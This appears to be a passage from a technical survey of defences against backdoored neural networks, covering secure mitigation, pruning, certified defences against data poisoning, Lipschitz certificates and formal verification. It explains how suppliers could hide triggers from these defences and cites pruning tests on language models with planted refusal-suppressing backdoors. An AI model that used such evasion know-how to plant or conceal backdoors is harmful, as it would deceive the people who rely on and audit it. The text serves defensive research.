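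The mitigator saves the defender computing time compared with learning the function from random samples. Decision trees that check at most log₂ n positions, for example, are 2/n-heavy. The known algorithm for learning them takes about n^(log n) time, which is about 10³⁰ for n = 1,000. Researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm exists even for some simpler functions of this kind. The mitigator needs only polynomial time, but for n = 1,000 the supplier's model must be wrong on at most one input in 36 million.

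### Correcting one answer at a time

A local mitigator returns only the answer for one input x*, which the attacker may have chosen. In the paper's example, a tax authority buys a model to flag fraudulent returns, but the supplier has built it so that a small change, such as writing "133 E 64th St." instead of "133 East 64th Street", gets a fraudulent return approved. Averaging the model's answers over small changes to x* would not help, because the supplier can corrupt the model's answers throughout the neighbourhood of x*.

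In the paper's simplest case, the inputs are spread uniformly over a convex region of n-dimensional space (one that contains the line segment between any two of its points), and the labels are numbers close to the values of a linear function h. The calculator trick would be to compute f(u) + f(x* − u) for a random point u. But x* − u is not uniformly distributed and may lie outside the region, so the supplier can corrupt f at those points.

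Correlated sampling solves this by finding two points on a straight line with x*, each of them uniformly distributed when taken alone:

1. Draw a point x uniformly from the region.
2. Follow the line from x* through x to the edge of the region, and call its length t.
3. Choose a second point x′ on this line at a distance r′ from x*, with probability density n · r′ⁿ⁻¹ / tⁿ.

The density gives more weight to distant points because most of the volume of a high-dimensional region is near its edge. In a 10-dimensional ball, only 1/1,024 of the volume is within half a radius of the centre, whereas choosing points uniformly along the line would put half of them there.

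Along the line, h equals α · r + β, where r is the distance from x* and β is the wanted value h(x*). Two points determine a straight line, so the estimate is

(1 − λ) · f(x) + λ · f(x′), with λ = r / (r − r′)

If h is 2 + 3r on this line, r is 0.9 and r′ is 0.8, then f(x) = 4.7, f(x′) = 4.4 and λ = 9. The estimate is −8 · 4.7 + 9 · 4.4 = 2, which is the correct value of h at r = 0. If the two answers are each wrong by 0.01 in opposite directions, the estimate is wrong by 0.17. Errors grow by a factor of order n because the sampled points near the edge are typically only about t/n apart.

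The supplier may also give arbitrary answers on up to 1% of inputs. The mitigator therefore draws many pairs, discards those with |λ| above 4n and takes the median of the remaining estimates. At least one pair in eight survives on average, and at most 32% of the surviving pairs contain a badly wrong value, so most of the remaining estimates are good and so is their median. With 320s pairs, or 640s queries, the method fails with probability at most 4e⁻ˢ. For s = 10, that is 6,400 queries and a failure rate of at most about 0.02%. The number of queries does not depend on n, and the defender needs no labelled data, whereas learning h from scratch takes on the order of n labelled examples.

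If the suspect model f is within δ/20n of the labels on 99% of inputs, where n is the number of values in an input, the answer is guaranteed to be within δ of the true value h(x*). A CIFAR-10 image has n = 3,072 values, so for δ = 0.1 the suspect model must be accurate to about 0.0000016. The supplier can still decide the answer within the margin of ±δ. For example, if a tax authority audits everyone whose score is above a threshold, the supplier could still protect people whose true score is at most δ above it.

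A refined version removes this bias if the noise in the true labels is symmetric and independent of the input. The defender compares f with clean labels to measure the systematic error the supplier has added, and subtracts it. She then splits the estimates into batches and averages the batch medians. The usual median of batch averages would be unsafe because a single corrupted value can spoil an average, and if a third of the estimates are corrupted, 56% of all batches of two contain at least one. With medians taken first, the supplier can no longer shift the expected answer at x*, and the error grows only by a factor of order n^0.9 for very large n. But with the constants in the proof, the bound on the failure probability drops below 1 only when s exceeds about 10¹⁷, so the result is asymptotic and does not cover models of realistic size.

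For polynomials of degree d, the defender samples d + 1 points on the line and fits a curve through them. The table compares the four constructions.

| Task | Accuracy needed from the suspect model | Defender's cost | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-heavy, yes-or-no labels | Error rate at most (τ/12)² | Polynomial in n, 1/τ and s | A whole model, statistically independent of the supplier's choices |
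| Near-linear | Within δ/20n on 99% of inputs | 640s queries per answer, no labels | Within δ of h(x*) |
| Linear with symmetric noise | Within δ/n on 90% of inputs | 2s queries and s labelled samples per answer | Within (1/n + ln s / s^¼) · δ of h(x*), no bias |
| Near-polynomial, degree d | Within δ / (4 · (80nd²)^d) on all but a share 1/20d of inputs | (d + 1) · s queries per answer, no labels | Within δ of h(x*) |

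In the last row, errors grow by a factor of about four trillion when n = 3,072 and d = 2. Some growth is unavoidable if the defender wants to recover the true function. For example, the polynomials 0 and (1 − ‖x‖²)^(d/2) are almost equal on nearly all of a high-dimensional ball, but they differ by 1 at its centre. Accuracy on ordinary inputs may therefore be very weak evidence of accuracy on the unusual inputs an attacker will choose.

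The difficulty comes from working with real numbers. Alam and Saalmann describe the older version of the method, which uses arithmetic modulo a prime, so nothing needs rounding. If the model is wrong on at most a 1/(3(d + 1)) fraction of inputs, then all d + 1 answers on a random line are right with probability at least 2/3, in which case the fitted curve gives the exact value at x*.

### When the suspect model is no help

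If the defender assumes nothing about the task, mitigation cannot in general be faster than learning from scratch. The paper takes the argument from a result about learning by Feldman (2009). Suppose a mitigator works for every distribution of inputs and labels. Somebody with no supplier at all could collect N labelled samples and treat them as if they were the whole world. Whenever the mitigator queries the suspect model, she answers with the label from her list. The mitigator returns a model that is accurate on the list, and if N is large enough, the model is accurate on the real task as well. She has learned the task for the price of the mitigation plus N samples, where N is of order

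(d · log(d/ε) + log(1/p)) / ε²

with d the VC dimension, ε the permitted error and p the permitted chance of failure.

This argument does not contradict the constructions above, because they assume uniformly distributed inputs and a finite list of samples is far from uniform. For a network with a VC dimension of several billion, N is in the trillions, so the argument does not rule out a mitigator, such as a pruning defence, that needs only 500 images. It also covers only defenders who query the model. The paper leaves open whether a defender who reads the weights could do better, although the result on obfuscated circuits in the detection game shows that reading the program does not always help.

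A simpler bound applies when the labels have no structure, for example when a coin toss decides the label of each string of 20 bits. One string's label then gives no information about the others, so the best possible mitigator memorises the labels it has seen and guesses the rest. A learner with about 20,000 samples and no model does as well as this mitigator does with 1,000 samples and 9,000 queries to an honest model.

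Structure can make a large difference. Cryptographers believe that no efficient algorithm can learn a parity from random samples with noisy labels, but the Goldreich–Levin algorithm finds the parity quickly if it can query a mostly correct model.

### Why a pruned network does not qualify

Suppose a pruning rule were a secure mitigator in the total variation sense. Every accurate network would then have to lead to almost the same distribution of outputs, so for any two accurate networks f₀ and f₁

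distance between D(f₀) and D(f₁) ≤ 2μ

where μ is the negligible distance that the definition allows. Take two honest networks that started training from different random weights. They usually disagree on some photographs, and they still do after a rule has removed a few channels from each. If the rule is deterministic, the distance between the two outputs is then 1, the largest possible value. The rule fails the definition although nobody has planted a backdoor, because a mask computed from the supplier's weights and applied to those same weights returns a network made of the supplier's choices.

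The definition lets the defender choose a weaker measure of distance. For pruning, a natural choice is the largest difference in attack success between the repaired network and a clean one, over all triggers in some family T. This choice would also solve a problem with the security theorem of Wei and colleagues, whose set of permitted changes had to include the trigger but exclude changes that turn a stop sign into a warning sign. If T includes such a change, both networks output "warning sign", so the change does not increase the distance.

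In experiments, the effect of pruning depends on which backdoor the attacker planted. *ToxScreen* (2026) describes pruning tests on language models with planted backdoors. Removing half of the attention heads reduced the success rate of a backdoor that suppresses refusals from about 21% to about 10%, and removing half of the MLP layers reduced it to about 7%. The models kept about 75% of their score on a test of general knowledge. A backdoor that affects sentiment survived the pruning and in some cases grew stronger as the model deteriorated.

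Riaño and colleagues pruned their spiking networks until clean accuracy had fallen by 4 points. In three of their combinations of network and dataset, attack success did not change at all, and the largest drops in the others were within random variation. They explain that the attacker leaves the correct labels on the poisoned recordings, so the network learns the trigger with the same neurons it uses for ordinary recordings. This would leave no separate backdoor neurons to prune.

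The nearest thing to a test of canonicalisation is Xu and colleagues' comparison with never-poisoned twins. Across four CIFAR-10 set-ups, the twins' accuracy spanned 3.07 points before any defence. It spanned less than a point after Fine-Pruning or any of four other defences that retrain the network, but still spanned 3.26 points after the unlearning method of Zeng and colleagues. Retraining seems to pull networks towards an accuracy that depends on the defence rather than the starting network. But two networks with the same accuracy can respond quite differently to a trigger such as a yellow square. A stronger test would compare the answers of the repaired network and the repaired twin on triggered images. A large difference would show that the supplier's influence survived, though a small one would be evidence only about the triggers tested.

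### What a theorem about pruning would have to prove

The global mitigator is a useful model because its first step resembles pruning: it uses the suspect network to decide which components matter and drops the rest. But no supplier can redefine the mitigator's components. The parity of positions 2 and 5 is the same function in every model, whereas the supplier decides what channel 37 of a network does and can rescale it, split it or swap it with channel 12. A theorem about pruning would first need a description of the units that is the same for every network computing the same function.

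It would then have to show that accuracy forces the rule to make the same selection for every supplier. For parities, the accuracy of f keeps the real coefficients above 2τ/3 and the others below τ/3. Accuracy does not constrain the units of a network in this way. The five-unit traffic-sign network with a backdoor unit and a canceller was correct on every input that its three ordinary units handled correctly, yet the supplier could make the two extra units arbitrarily large.

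Finally, the weights that remain after pruning would have to lose their dependence on the supplier. The global mitigator achieves this by estimating every coefficient again from clean data. A buyer could imitate it by keeping only the mask, discarding all the supplier's weights and training the smaller network from a random start. Suppose she uses one of K masks that she fixed in advance, and that for each mask honest training has a probability of at most q of producing a network that a given trigger fools. Then

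probability that the supplier's trigger works ≤ K · q

even if she uses the same clean images to choose the mask and to train. With K = 1,000 and q = 0.001%, the bound is 1%. With all 2⁴⁸¹⁰ masks of the network that Wu and Wang used, it is worthless. If the mask depends only on the supplier's weights, as in Lipschitz pruning, the factor K disappears, because the supplier has fixed the mask before the buyer draws her images and her random start.

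This argument is easy because the method discards nearly everything the buyer paid for. The method is useful only if the mask greatly reduces the data needed for training, so that a few hundred images are enough where the full network needs 50,000. No theorem shows that it does. The argument also doesn't cover ordinary fine-tuning after pruning, which starts from the supplier's weights.

Pruning a model before applying a secure mitigator would not strengthen the mitigator's guarantee, because the mitigator accepts any model that is accurate enough. Pruning could also push the accuracy below the required level. The paper lists using the network's architecture or weights as an open direction, and a theorem about pruning would belong there.

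### Towards practical networks

*Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024) develops part of this approach by automating the search for rules like the one for the calculator. Its system runs a program on random inputs, fits candidate rules by regression and verifies them formally. The researchers tested it on 80 functions from science and machine learning. Formal verification requires a program that defines the right answer, and no such program exists for recognising stop signs.

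*Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (2025) studies classifiers that separate two classes with a flat boundary. It attaches a corrector to a trained classifier so that small changes to the input no longer flip the answer. The corrector uses the same random seed for all inputs, so the corrected classifier is deterministic. However, it requires a classifier that is already fairly insensitive to noise. The paper's learning algorithm is designed to produce one, but a malicious supplier would have no reason to do so.

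Kaneko calls oblivious defence the natural response for a defender who cannot obtain examples of the trigger. But Vafa's slides for the April lecture, *Backdoors in ML* (2026), still list as open questions which mathematical structure mitigation needs, how well it can work in practice, and whether natural language has any useful form of self-correction.

To correct the answer for a photograph of a stop sign with a yellow square, the defender would have to generate several other images whose labels together determine the label of the first. The obstacle is that each of these images must also look like an ordinary photograph drawn at random. Points on a straight line through two photographs are blends of the two and do not look like ordinary photographs, so a network's accuracy on real road signs is no evidence that it labels the blends correctly.

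## Certificates for the training process and for the pruned model

Nobody knows how to make a traffic-sign network correct its own answers, but a defender can still prove guarantees about one by assuming other limits on the attacker. Most published certificates against backdoors assume a limit on how many training examples the attacker can add or change, which suits a company that trains its own network on public data. The buyer of a finished network needs a limit on the trigger instead, and a simple bound based on such a limit works for small pruned networks.

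### Voting over separate parts of the data

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training set into k parts, train a separate network on each part and combine the networks' predictions by vote. A fixed hash function assigns each image to a part based only on the image and its label. Adding or removing one image therefore changes one part and at most one vote.

Suppose a company splits the 8,612 traffic-sign images into 100 parts of about 86 each. For one photograph, 58 networks vote "stop", 31 vote "speed limit" and 11 vote "warning". Each image that the attacker adds can move one vote from "stop" to "speed limit", which narrows the gap of 27 votes by 2. After 13 such images the count is 45 to 44, and "stop" still wins. If n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the top two classes, the answer cannot change as long as the number of added or removed images is at most

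(n₁ − n₂) / 2, rounded down

with one vote taken off the gap first if ties go to the runner-up. Altering an existing image counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, because the altered image may land in a different part. The company can therefore tolerate 13 new images or 6 altered ones.

The theorem also holds in reverse, which matters because the company has only the possibly poisoned data. If its networks have a gap of 27 votes, then the same procedure without the attacker's 13 images would have given the same answer, even for a photograph with a yellow square. But the certificate only compares two ensembles, and the one without poison may also misread the sign. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states that the method protects against backdoors on the assumption that the trigger does not already work on a model trained without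 poisoned data. Secure mitigation has the same limitation.

The table shows this trade-off. Its last column gives the number of added or removed images at which half of the test images still have a correct, certified label.

| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
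| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

More parts mean more votes, but each network learns from fewer images. The certified number of images can never exceed k/2, where k is the number of parts. On CIFAR-10, nine images are 0.018% of the training set, while the attack by Qi and colleagues used 150 mislabelled images. To withstand 86 added images, or 1% of the traffic-sign data, the company would need a lead of at least 172 votes, and therefore at least 172 networks, each trained on about 50 images.

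If the attacker can change only the labels, every network can safely learn from all the images without their labels, then use the labels from only its own part of the data. With 1,000 parts, Levine and Feizi's version for this case reaches 89.02% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and for half of the test images it tolerates 392 changed training labels.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the certificates by using each image to train several networks, chosen in a fixed pattern. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes n clean examples to learn, a training set of N examples can tolerate only on the order of N/n poisoned ones. With 50,000 training images and a task that takes 1,000 to learn, that is around 50. If the conjecture is true, voting among networks trained on parts of the data is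 already optimal up to a constant factor, provided each network uses the most data-efficient learning method available.

### Noise and privacy

Voting over parts limits the attacker's influence by keeping the images apart. Randomised smoothing does it with noise. In its original form it protects a single prediction: the defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times and returns the most common answer. If that answer has a probability of at least p, it stays the same for every change to the input with a norm below

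σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For p = 0.9 it is 1.28, so σ = 0.5 gives a radius of 0.64. The proof relies on the fact that moving an image slightly also moves its cloud of noisy copies slightly, and the two clouds mostly overlap.

The same argument works if the "input" is the whole training set together with the test image. An early version added noise to every training image, but Levine and Feizi point out that its largest certificate on 13,007 handwritten digits covered a total change of two pixels. Leaving most images out of each training run works better. If the attacker has poisoned 10 of 50,000 images and each run draws 500 at random, about 90% of the runs contain no poisoned image.

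Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, combine random subsets of the training data with added noise. They assume limits on the number of altered training images, the change to each image and its label, and the change to the test image. The defender draws a random subset, adds noise to the images, labels and test image, trains a model, and repeats the process. To bound the attacker's influence, Rose and Oprea group the possible subsets by their number of altered images, bound the effect within each group, and average the bounds, weighted by each group's probability. They obtain the first certificates for combining random subsets with Gaussian, Laplace or uniform noise against attackers who can alter a limited number of images, with a change of limited norm to each.

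Differential privacy leads to the same place from another direction. Its original purpose is to stop the output of a computation from revealing whether one person's record was in the data. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets X and X′ that differ in a permitted way and any set B of outcomes,

Pr[M(X) in B] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X′) in B] + δ

If nobody can tell from the output whether a record was in the training data, the record cannot have changed the output much. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (May 2026) turns this into a certificate. Let p₁ be a lower bound on the probability of the winning label and p₂ an upper bound on that of the runner-up. Rearranging the differential privacy inequality shows that, after an attack, the probability of the winner is at least e^(−ε)(p₁ − δ) and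 the probability of not getting the runner-up is at least e^(−ε)(1 − p₂ − δ). If these two bounds add up to more than 1, the winner is still ahead. Most procedures satisfy differential privacy for many pairs of ε and δ, and the defender may use the best pair for each bound.

A privacy profile lists the smallest δ for every ε. Profiles are useful because the defender can combine those of different steps by computer. A backdoor attack has two steps, poisoning and triggering, so the defender needs one profile for the training and another for the test image.

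Consider voting over 100 parts with Gaussian noise (σ = 0.5) on the test photograph. Suppose 90% of the votes, over all parts and all draws of the noise, are for "stop". If the attacker adds 10 images, up to 10 parts may turn against "stop", which leaves it with 80 of the 90 votes from the untouched parts. It still needs 50. The noise therefore has to keep its share among these parts from falling from 80/90 to 50/90, which it does for every trigger of norm below

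0.5 · (Φ⁻¹(80/90) − Φ⁻¹(50/90)) ≈ 0.54

The paper's formula for voting combined with test-time noise gives the same result, and the other rows follow in the same way.

| Images added by the attacker | Largest certified trigger norm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 0.42 |
| 30 | 0.25 |
| 40 | 0 |

At 40 images, the certificate runs out just where voting without noise would, since 90 votes against 10 is a gap of 80.

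The second training method in the paper, DP-SGD, uses one network at a time. At every step it includes each image with a small probability γ, scales each image's gradient down to a norm of at most 1, sums the gradients and adds Gaussian noise. With the paper's settings for CIFAR-10 (σ = 3 and γ = 128/50,000), a step behaves roughly as if one image shifted the result by 1 under noise with a standard deviation of σ/γ ≈ 1,172. Over 3,125 steps (eight passes through the data), the shift grows by a factor of √3,125 ≈ 56 relative to the noise, so R images shift the outcome by about 0.048 · R standard deviations. If 90% of such networks agree on a label, that label should not change when up to 1.28 / 0.048 ≈ 26 images are added or removed. This is an estimate, and the real certificates use exact numerical bounds.

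In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, these bounds certified more test images than an earlier analysis of DP-SGD, which relied on the false assumption that r changed images could shift the sum of the gradients no further than one image could, when they can shift it r times as far. Certification lowers accuracy, and it takes more computing time because the defender has to train many networks to estimate p₁. The researchers started from a network pre-trained on ImageNet, and the certificate covers only the images added afterwards, so it doesn't protect against an attacker who poisoned the pre-training data.

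### When someone else trained the network

These certificates apply to a training procedure and hold because the defender runs it. A supplier who sells finished weights could have poisoned all 100 parts or skipped the procedure. A buyer cannot tell from the weights whether the supplier added the noise that DP-SGD requires. A supplier who did add noise could have chosen it instead of sampling it at random, much as the supplier in Goldwasser and colleagues' random-feature backdoor chose the supposedly random weights.

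The buyer can still apply smoothing to the finished network at test time, since this needs only the network's answers. The certificate guarantees that the smoothed answer is stable, but not that it is correct. As *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* points out, a supplier can corrupt the answers all around a chosen photograph without a visible loss of accuracy. If the network labels 99% of the noisy copies of a stickered stop sign "speed limit", smoothing with σ = 0.5 returns that label and certifies it within a radius of 1.16. Poisoned data can be enough to cause this error, even when the training run itself is honest.

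In *Authority Backdoor*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) use smoothing to deliberately protect a backdoor. The trigger is a key that comes from the owner's hardware, and a stolen copy of the network is useless without it. One such network had 94.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the key and 6.02% without it. Thieves who knew about this protection could at first reconstruct a working key by optimisation. After Yang and colleagues trained the network with noise and smoothed it, the best reconstructed key gave 9.25% accuracy, no better than the 9.47% without any key.

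### Certified detection

A certificate can cover a malicious supplier if it limits the trigger. *CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) allows the attacker full control over training and guarantees that its detector raises an alarm under a stated condition. The buyer takes one image from each class, adds Gaussian noise to it many times and records how often the network gives each label. She averages these frequencies over the classes and takes the largest average as the network's score. For a clean network with ten classes, the score should be close to 0.1. If a small trigger works reliably, the network also gives the attacker's label to many noisy copies of ordinary images, and the score rises. To find a threshold S, the buyer trains a few networks of the same design on her own small set of clean images and computes their scores.

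Let π be the lowest share of noisy copies of a triggered image that still get the attacker's label, and let Δ be the largest norm of the trigger. Removing the trigger moves the cloud of noisy copies by at most Δ, so by the smoothing argument at least a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(π) − Δ/σ) of the copies of the ordinary image get the attacker's label too. This share is above the threshold if

Δ < σ · (Φ⁻¹(π) − Φ⁻¹(S))

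With σ = 0.5, S = 0.3 and π = 0.95, the detector is guaranteed to detect triggers with a norm below 1.08. If the trigger is sensitive to noise and π is only 0.4, the limit is 0.14.

Xiang and colleagues tested the detector on random patterns with a norm of at most 0.75 that worked more than 90% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it caught 98% of them, all with a guarantee, and wrongly flagged 6% of clean networks. On Tiny ImageNet it caught 72%, including 40% with a guarantee, and flagged 10% of clean networks. They also prove a bound on false alarms, assuming that the buyer's own networks, trained on few images, tend to score higher than honest networks trained on more data.

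The buyer knows neither π nor Δ, so she cannot check whether the guarantee applies to her network, and the supplier can avoid it with a larger or more fragile trigger. Fragility is a serious drawback for an attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign, because the camera adds noise, but a minor one for an attacker who sends the image as a file. The guarantee also covers only backdoors with a single trigger and a single target label. Since the detector is an efficient test, an undetectable backdoor must violate the guarantee's condition whenever the bound on false alarms holds.

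*RPP* (2026) also offers certified detection of individual poisoned training images before training starts, with particular attention to datasets in which some classes are much larger than others. It needs the training data, so again only the company can use it.

### A bound for the pruned network

A buyer who prunes a network can also compute a certificate for the pruned network. The derivation below applies a standard Lipschitz argument to the case of one hidden layer and does not come from any paper cited here.

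Take the score for "stop" and subtract the score for a rival class such as "speed limit". The difference is the margin

M(x) = Σ uⱼ · hⱼ(x) + constant, where hⱼ(x) = max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

The sum is over the units the defender kept, wⱼ is the vector of unit j's incoming weights, and uⱼ is the unit's outgoing weight to "stop" minus its outgoing weight to the rival. The attacker can add any trigger δ with norm at most r.

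1. The weighted sum entering unit j changes by wⱼ·δ, which is at most r · ‖wⱼ‖ in size.
2. Replacing negative numbers by 0 never magnifies a difference, so hⱼ also changes by at most r · ‖wⱼ‖.
3. The unit passes this change on multiplied by uⱼ. Adding up the units gives

|M(x + δ) − M(x)| ≤ r · Σ |uⱼ| · ‖wⱼ‖

If an image's margin over each rival class exceeds the bound for that class, no trigger of norm r or less can change the predicted class.

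Call |uⱼ| · ‖wⱼ‖ the gain of unit j, and suppose the four units of the invented traffic-sign network have the following gains.

| Unit | Role | Gain | Gain after pruning unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | Ordinary | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | Ordinary | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | Backdoor | 12 | 0 |
| Total | | 14 | 2 |
| Bound for r = 0.5 | | 7 | 1 |

Before pruning, a trigger of norm 0.5 might move the margin by 7 points. After pruning, it can move the margin by at most 1, so every image with a margin above 1 is safe from it. The yellow square adds 10 points through a unit with a gain of 12, so its norm must be at least 10/12 ≈ 0.83, which is larger than 0.5. If its norm is 1, the bound after pruning is 2 points, still below the 4.2 points by which "stop" was ahead.

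The defender can check this herself. If the pruned network labels 230 of 250 held-back photographs correctly and with a margin above the bound, no permitted trigger can make it misclassify more than 8% of the 250. Whether a photograph passes this test does not depend on which trigger the attacker chooses, so Hoeffding's inequality extends the result to new photographs for all triggers at once. With 95% probability, at most about 16% of new photographs are at risk of being misclassified because of a trigger.

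The proof holds however the defender found the mask. She could use Fine-Pruning, invertible masks or guesswork, and could try several rules on other images before testing the best one on the 250 test images. Earlier sections considered whether a pruning rule can be proved to remove every backdoor in some set. Such a proof is unnecessary for any network that passes certification, because the certificate checks the pruned network itself. The guarantee is bounded and covers only that network, and its only assumption about the attacker is that the trigger's norm is at most r.

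### Rescaling, splitting and spreading

Rescaling a unit does not change its gain, so it does not change the bound. Splitting unit 4 into 20 copies gives each copy a gain of 0.6, so a rule that ranks units by gain would rank them too low. But the certificate uses their total gain, which is still 12.

The check also catches the case in which pruning 12 of the 20 copies seemed to remove the backdoor until the attacker used a slightly larger square. The eight remaining copies bring the total gain to 2 + 8 · 0.6 = 6.8. For a trigger of norm 1, the bound is 6.8 points, more than the lead of 4.2, so the network fails the check even though the measured attack success rate is zero. A network in which pruning activates a dormant backdoor also fails the check if the defender computes the bound after pruning.

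Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations*, describe the general principle, which is to represent a network by the products of the weights along every path from an input to an output. Rescaling leaves these products unchanged because each path through a unit contains one incoming and one outgoing weight, whose scaling factors cancel. For a single hidden layer, the gain of a unit is the norm of its products. They use the products to prove a different theorem, which bounds how much the output changes when the weights change, for instance through pruning.

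The supplier can still defeat the certificate by spreading the backdoor over units that the network needs. If the supplier builds it into the three ordinary units and their gains become 4.8, 4.6 and 4.6, the total is 14 again, and no pruning mask can reduce it without ruining the network. The bound for r = 0.5 is then 7, no photograph has a margin that large, and the defender can certify nothing. She can see that she has no guarantee, whereas Fine-Pruning would give her an accurate network and no warning. The failed certification does not prove that there is a backdoor, since a clean network with large weights would give the same result.

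The impossibility theorems also apply here. If an undetectable backdoor works with triggers of norm r or less, a valid certificate must reject the images on which the backdoor works. Like the scores of an efficient pruning rule, the certificate must then be nearly the same for the clean reference network, so customers of an honest supplier of such networks would not get a certificate either.

### Where the bound is too weak

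The sum of gains assumes that one trigger can push every unit in its worst direction at once. If the incoming weight vectors of the three ordinary units are at right angles to each other, the true maximum for r = 1 is at most √(0.8² + 0.6² + 0.6²) ≈ 1.17, but the bound is 2. The gap can be far wider with thousands of units.

The problem is much worse in deep networks, because the simplest bound multiplies the norms of the layers. If each of 18 layers can stretch a difference by a factor of 1.5, the product is about 1,480, and the bound would allow a trigger of norm 0.5 to move the margin by about 740 points. Path products avoid the dependence on scaling and cover networks with convolutions, skip connections and batch normalisation, though not attention. Gonon and colleagues can compute the sum of these products for an 18-layer network in 15 milliseconds. The sum also bounds the effect of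 changes to the input, but it still includes paths that may never be active together.

The restriction to small norms excludes many real triggers. A 5 × 5 colour patch can have a norm of 8.7, and for r = 8.7 the bound for the pruned example is 17 points. Slight warps of the whole image can also have a large norm, since they change many pixels at once. For patches there is a better bound. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, a patch changes each number it covers by at most 1, so it moves unit j by at most the sum of the sizes of the weights it touches. The defender computes

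Σ |uⱼ| · (sum of |wⱼᵢ| over the pixel values i under the patch)

for every position and takes the largest value. A 32 × 32 image has only 784 positions for a 5 × 5 patch. Rescaling and splitting have no effect on this version either.

Finally, a low total gain does not by itself make more photographs safe. Dividing all outgoing weights by 10 cuts the total gain from 2 to 0.2, but it also cuts every margin by the same factor, so exactly the same photographs are safe. A defender who adds the total gain to her pruning objective as a regulariser also has to watch the margins. Removing useful units reduces both the gain and the margins, and if the margins shrink faster, she loses both clean accuracy and certified images.

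### Verifying that no trigger exists

Formal verification replaces these loose sums with a much more detailed calculation. Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, try to prove that no stamp of a given size, whatever its position and pixel values, makes the network assign a chosen label to at least a share θ of images. They assume that the attacker puts the same stamp in the same place on every image, so the proof doesn't cover triggers that vary from image to image.

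Their method starts with a small random group of K images. For each stamp position, it treats the pixels under the stamp as unknowns and computes linear upper and lower bounds on every neuron's value, layer by layer. For each image, these bounds give a set of conditions that a successful stamp must meet. If no choice of pixel values meets the conditions for all K images, no stamp at that position fools the whole group. When the bounds are too loose to decide, the method searches for an actual trigger by optimisation.

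Repeating this for many groups gives a statement about all images. A stamp that works on 90% of images fools a random group of five at least 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time, so if such a stamp existed, proving many groups in a row safe would be very unlikely. In one of their examples, the statistical test accepted after 95 groups that the network had no such backdoor. Their test is cautious, since six groups are enough for 99% confidence if all of them are proven safe (0.41⁶ is below 0.5%).

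They ran the method on 51 networks that classify handwritten digits, with a 3 × 3 stamp. Most had three to five hidden layers with 10 to 50 neurons each. The largest had three layers of 1,024 neurons, and three others were small convolutional networks. For one fixed group of 100 images, they proved in 455 of 510 combinations of network and target label that no stamp makes the network assign the target label to all 100 images. This took almost four hours for the network with 1,024 neurons per layer.

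That check would miss a stamp that works on 99 of the 100 images. Pham and Sun tested the more useful claim, about stamps that succeed 80% or 90% of the time, on only six networks, each with at most five layers of 50 neurons. For a success rate of 90% and groups of five, they verified three of the six for all ten target labels and a fourth for nine. One of these four took close to six hours and another close to eight. In a fifth network, which nobody had tampered with, the search found two stamps that each sent at least 80% of images to one label. Khaddaj and colleagues would call these natural features, but a buyer would want to know about them as much as about planted backdoors.

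The running time grows with the cube of the width of the largest layer and the square of the number of layers. Pruning helps, since halving the width of every layer cuts the running time to roughly an eighth. But even the largest network in these tests had only three hidden layers and about 3 million weights, compared with 11 million in a network like the one Wu and Wang pruned, and it was tested on small greyscale images.
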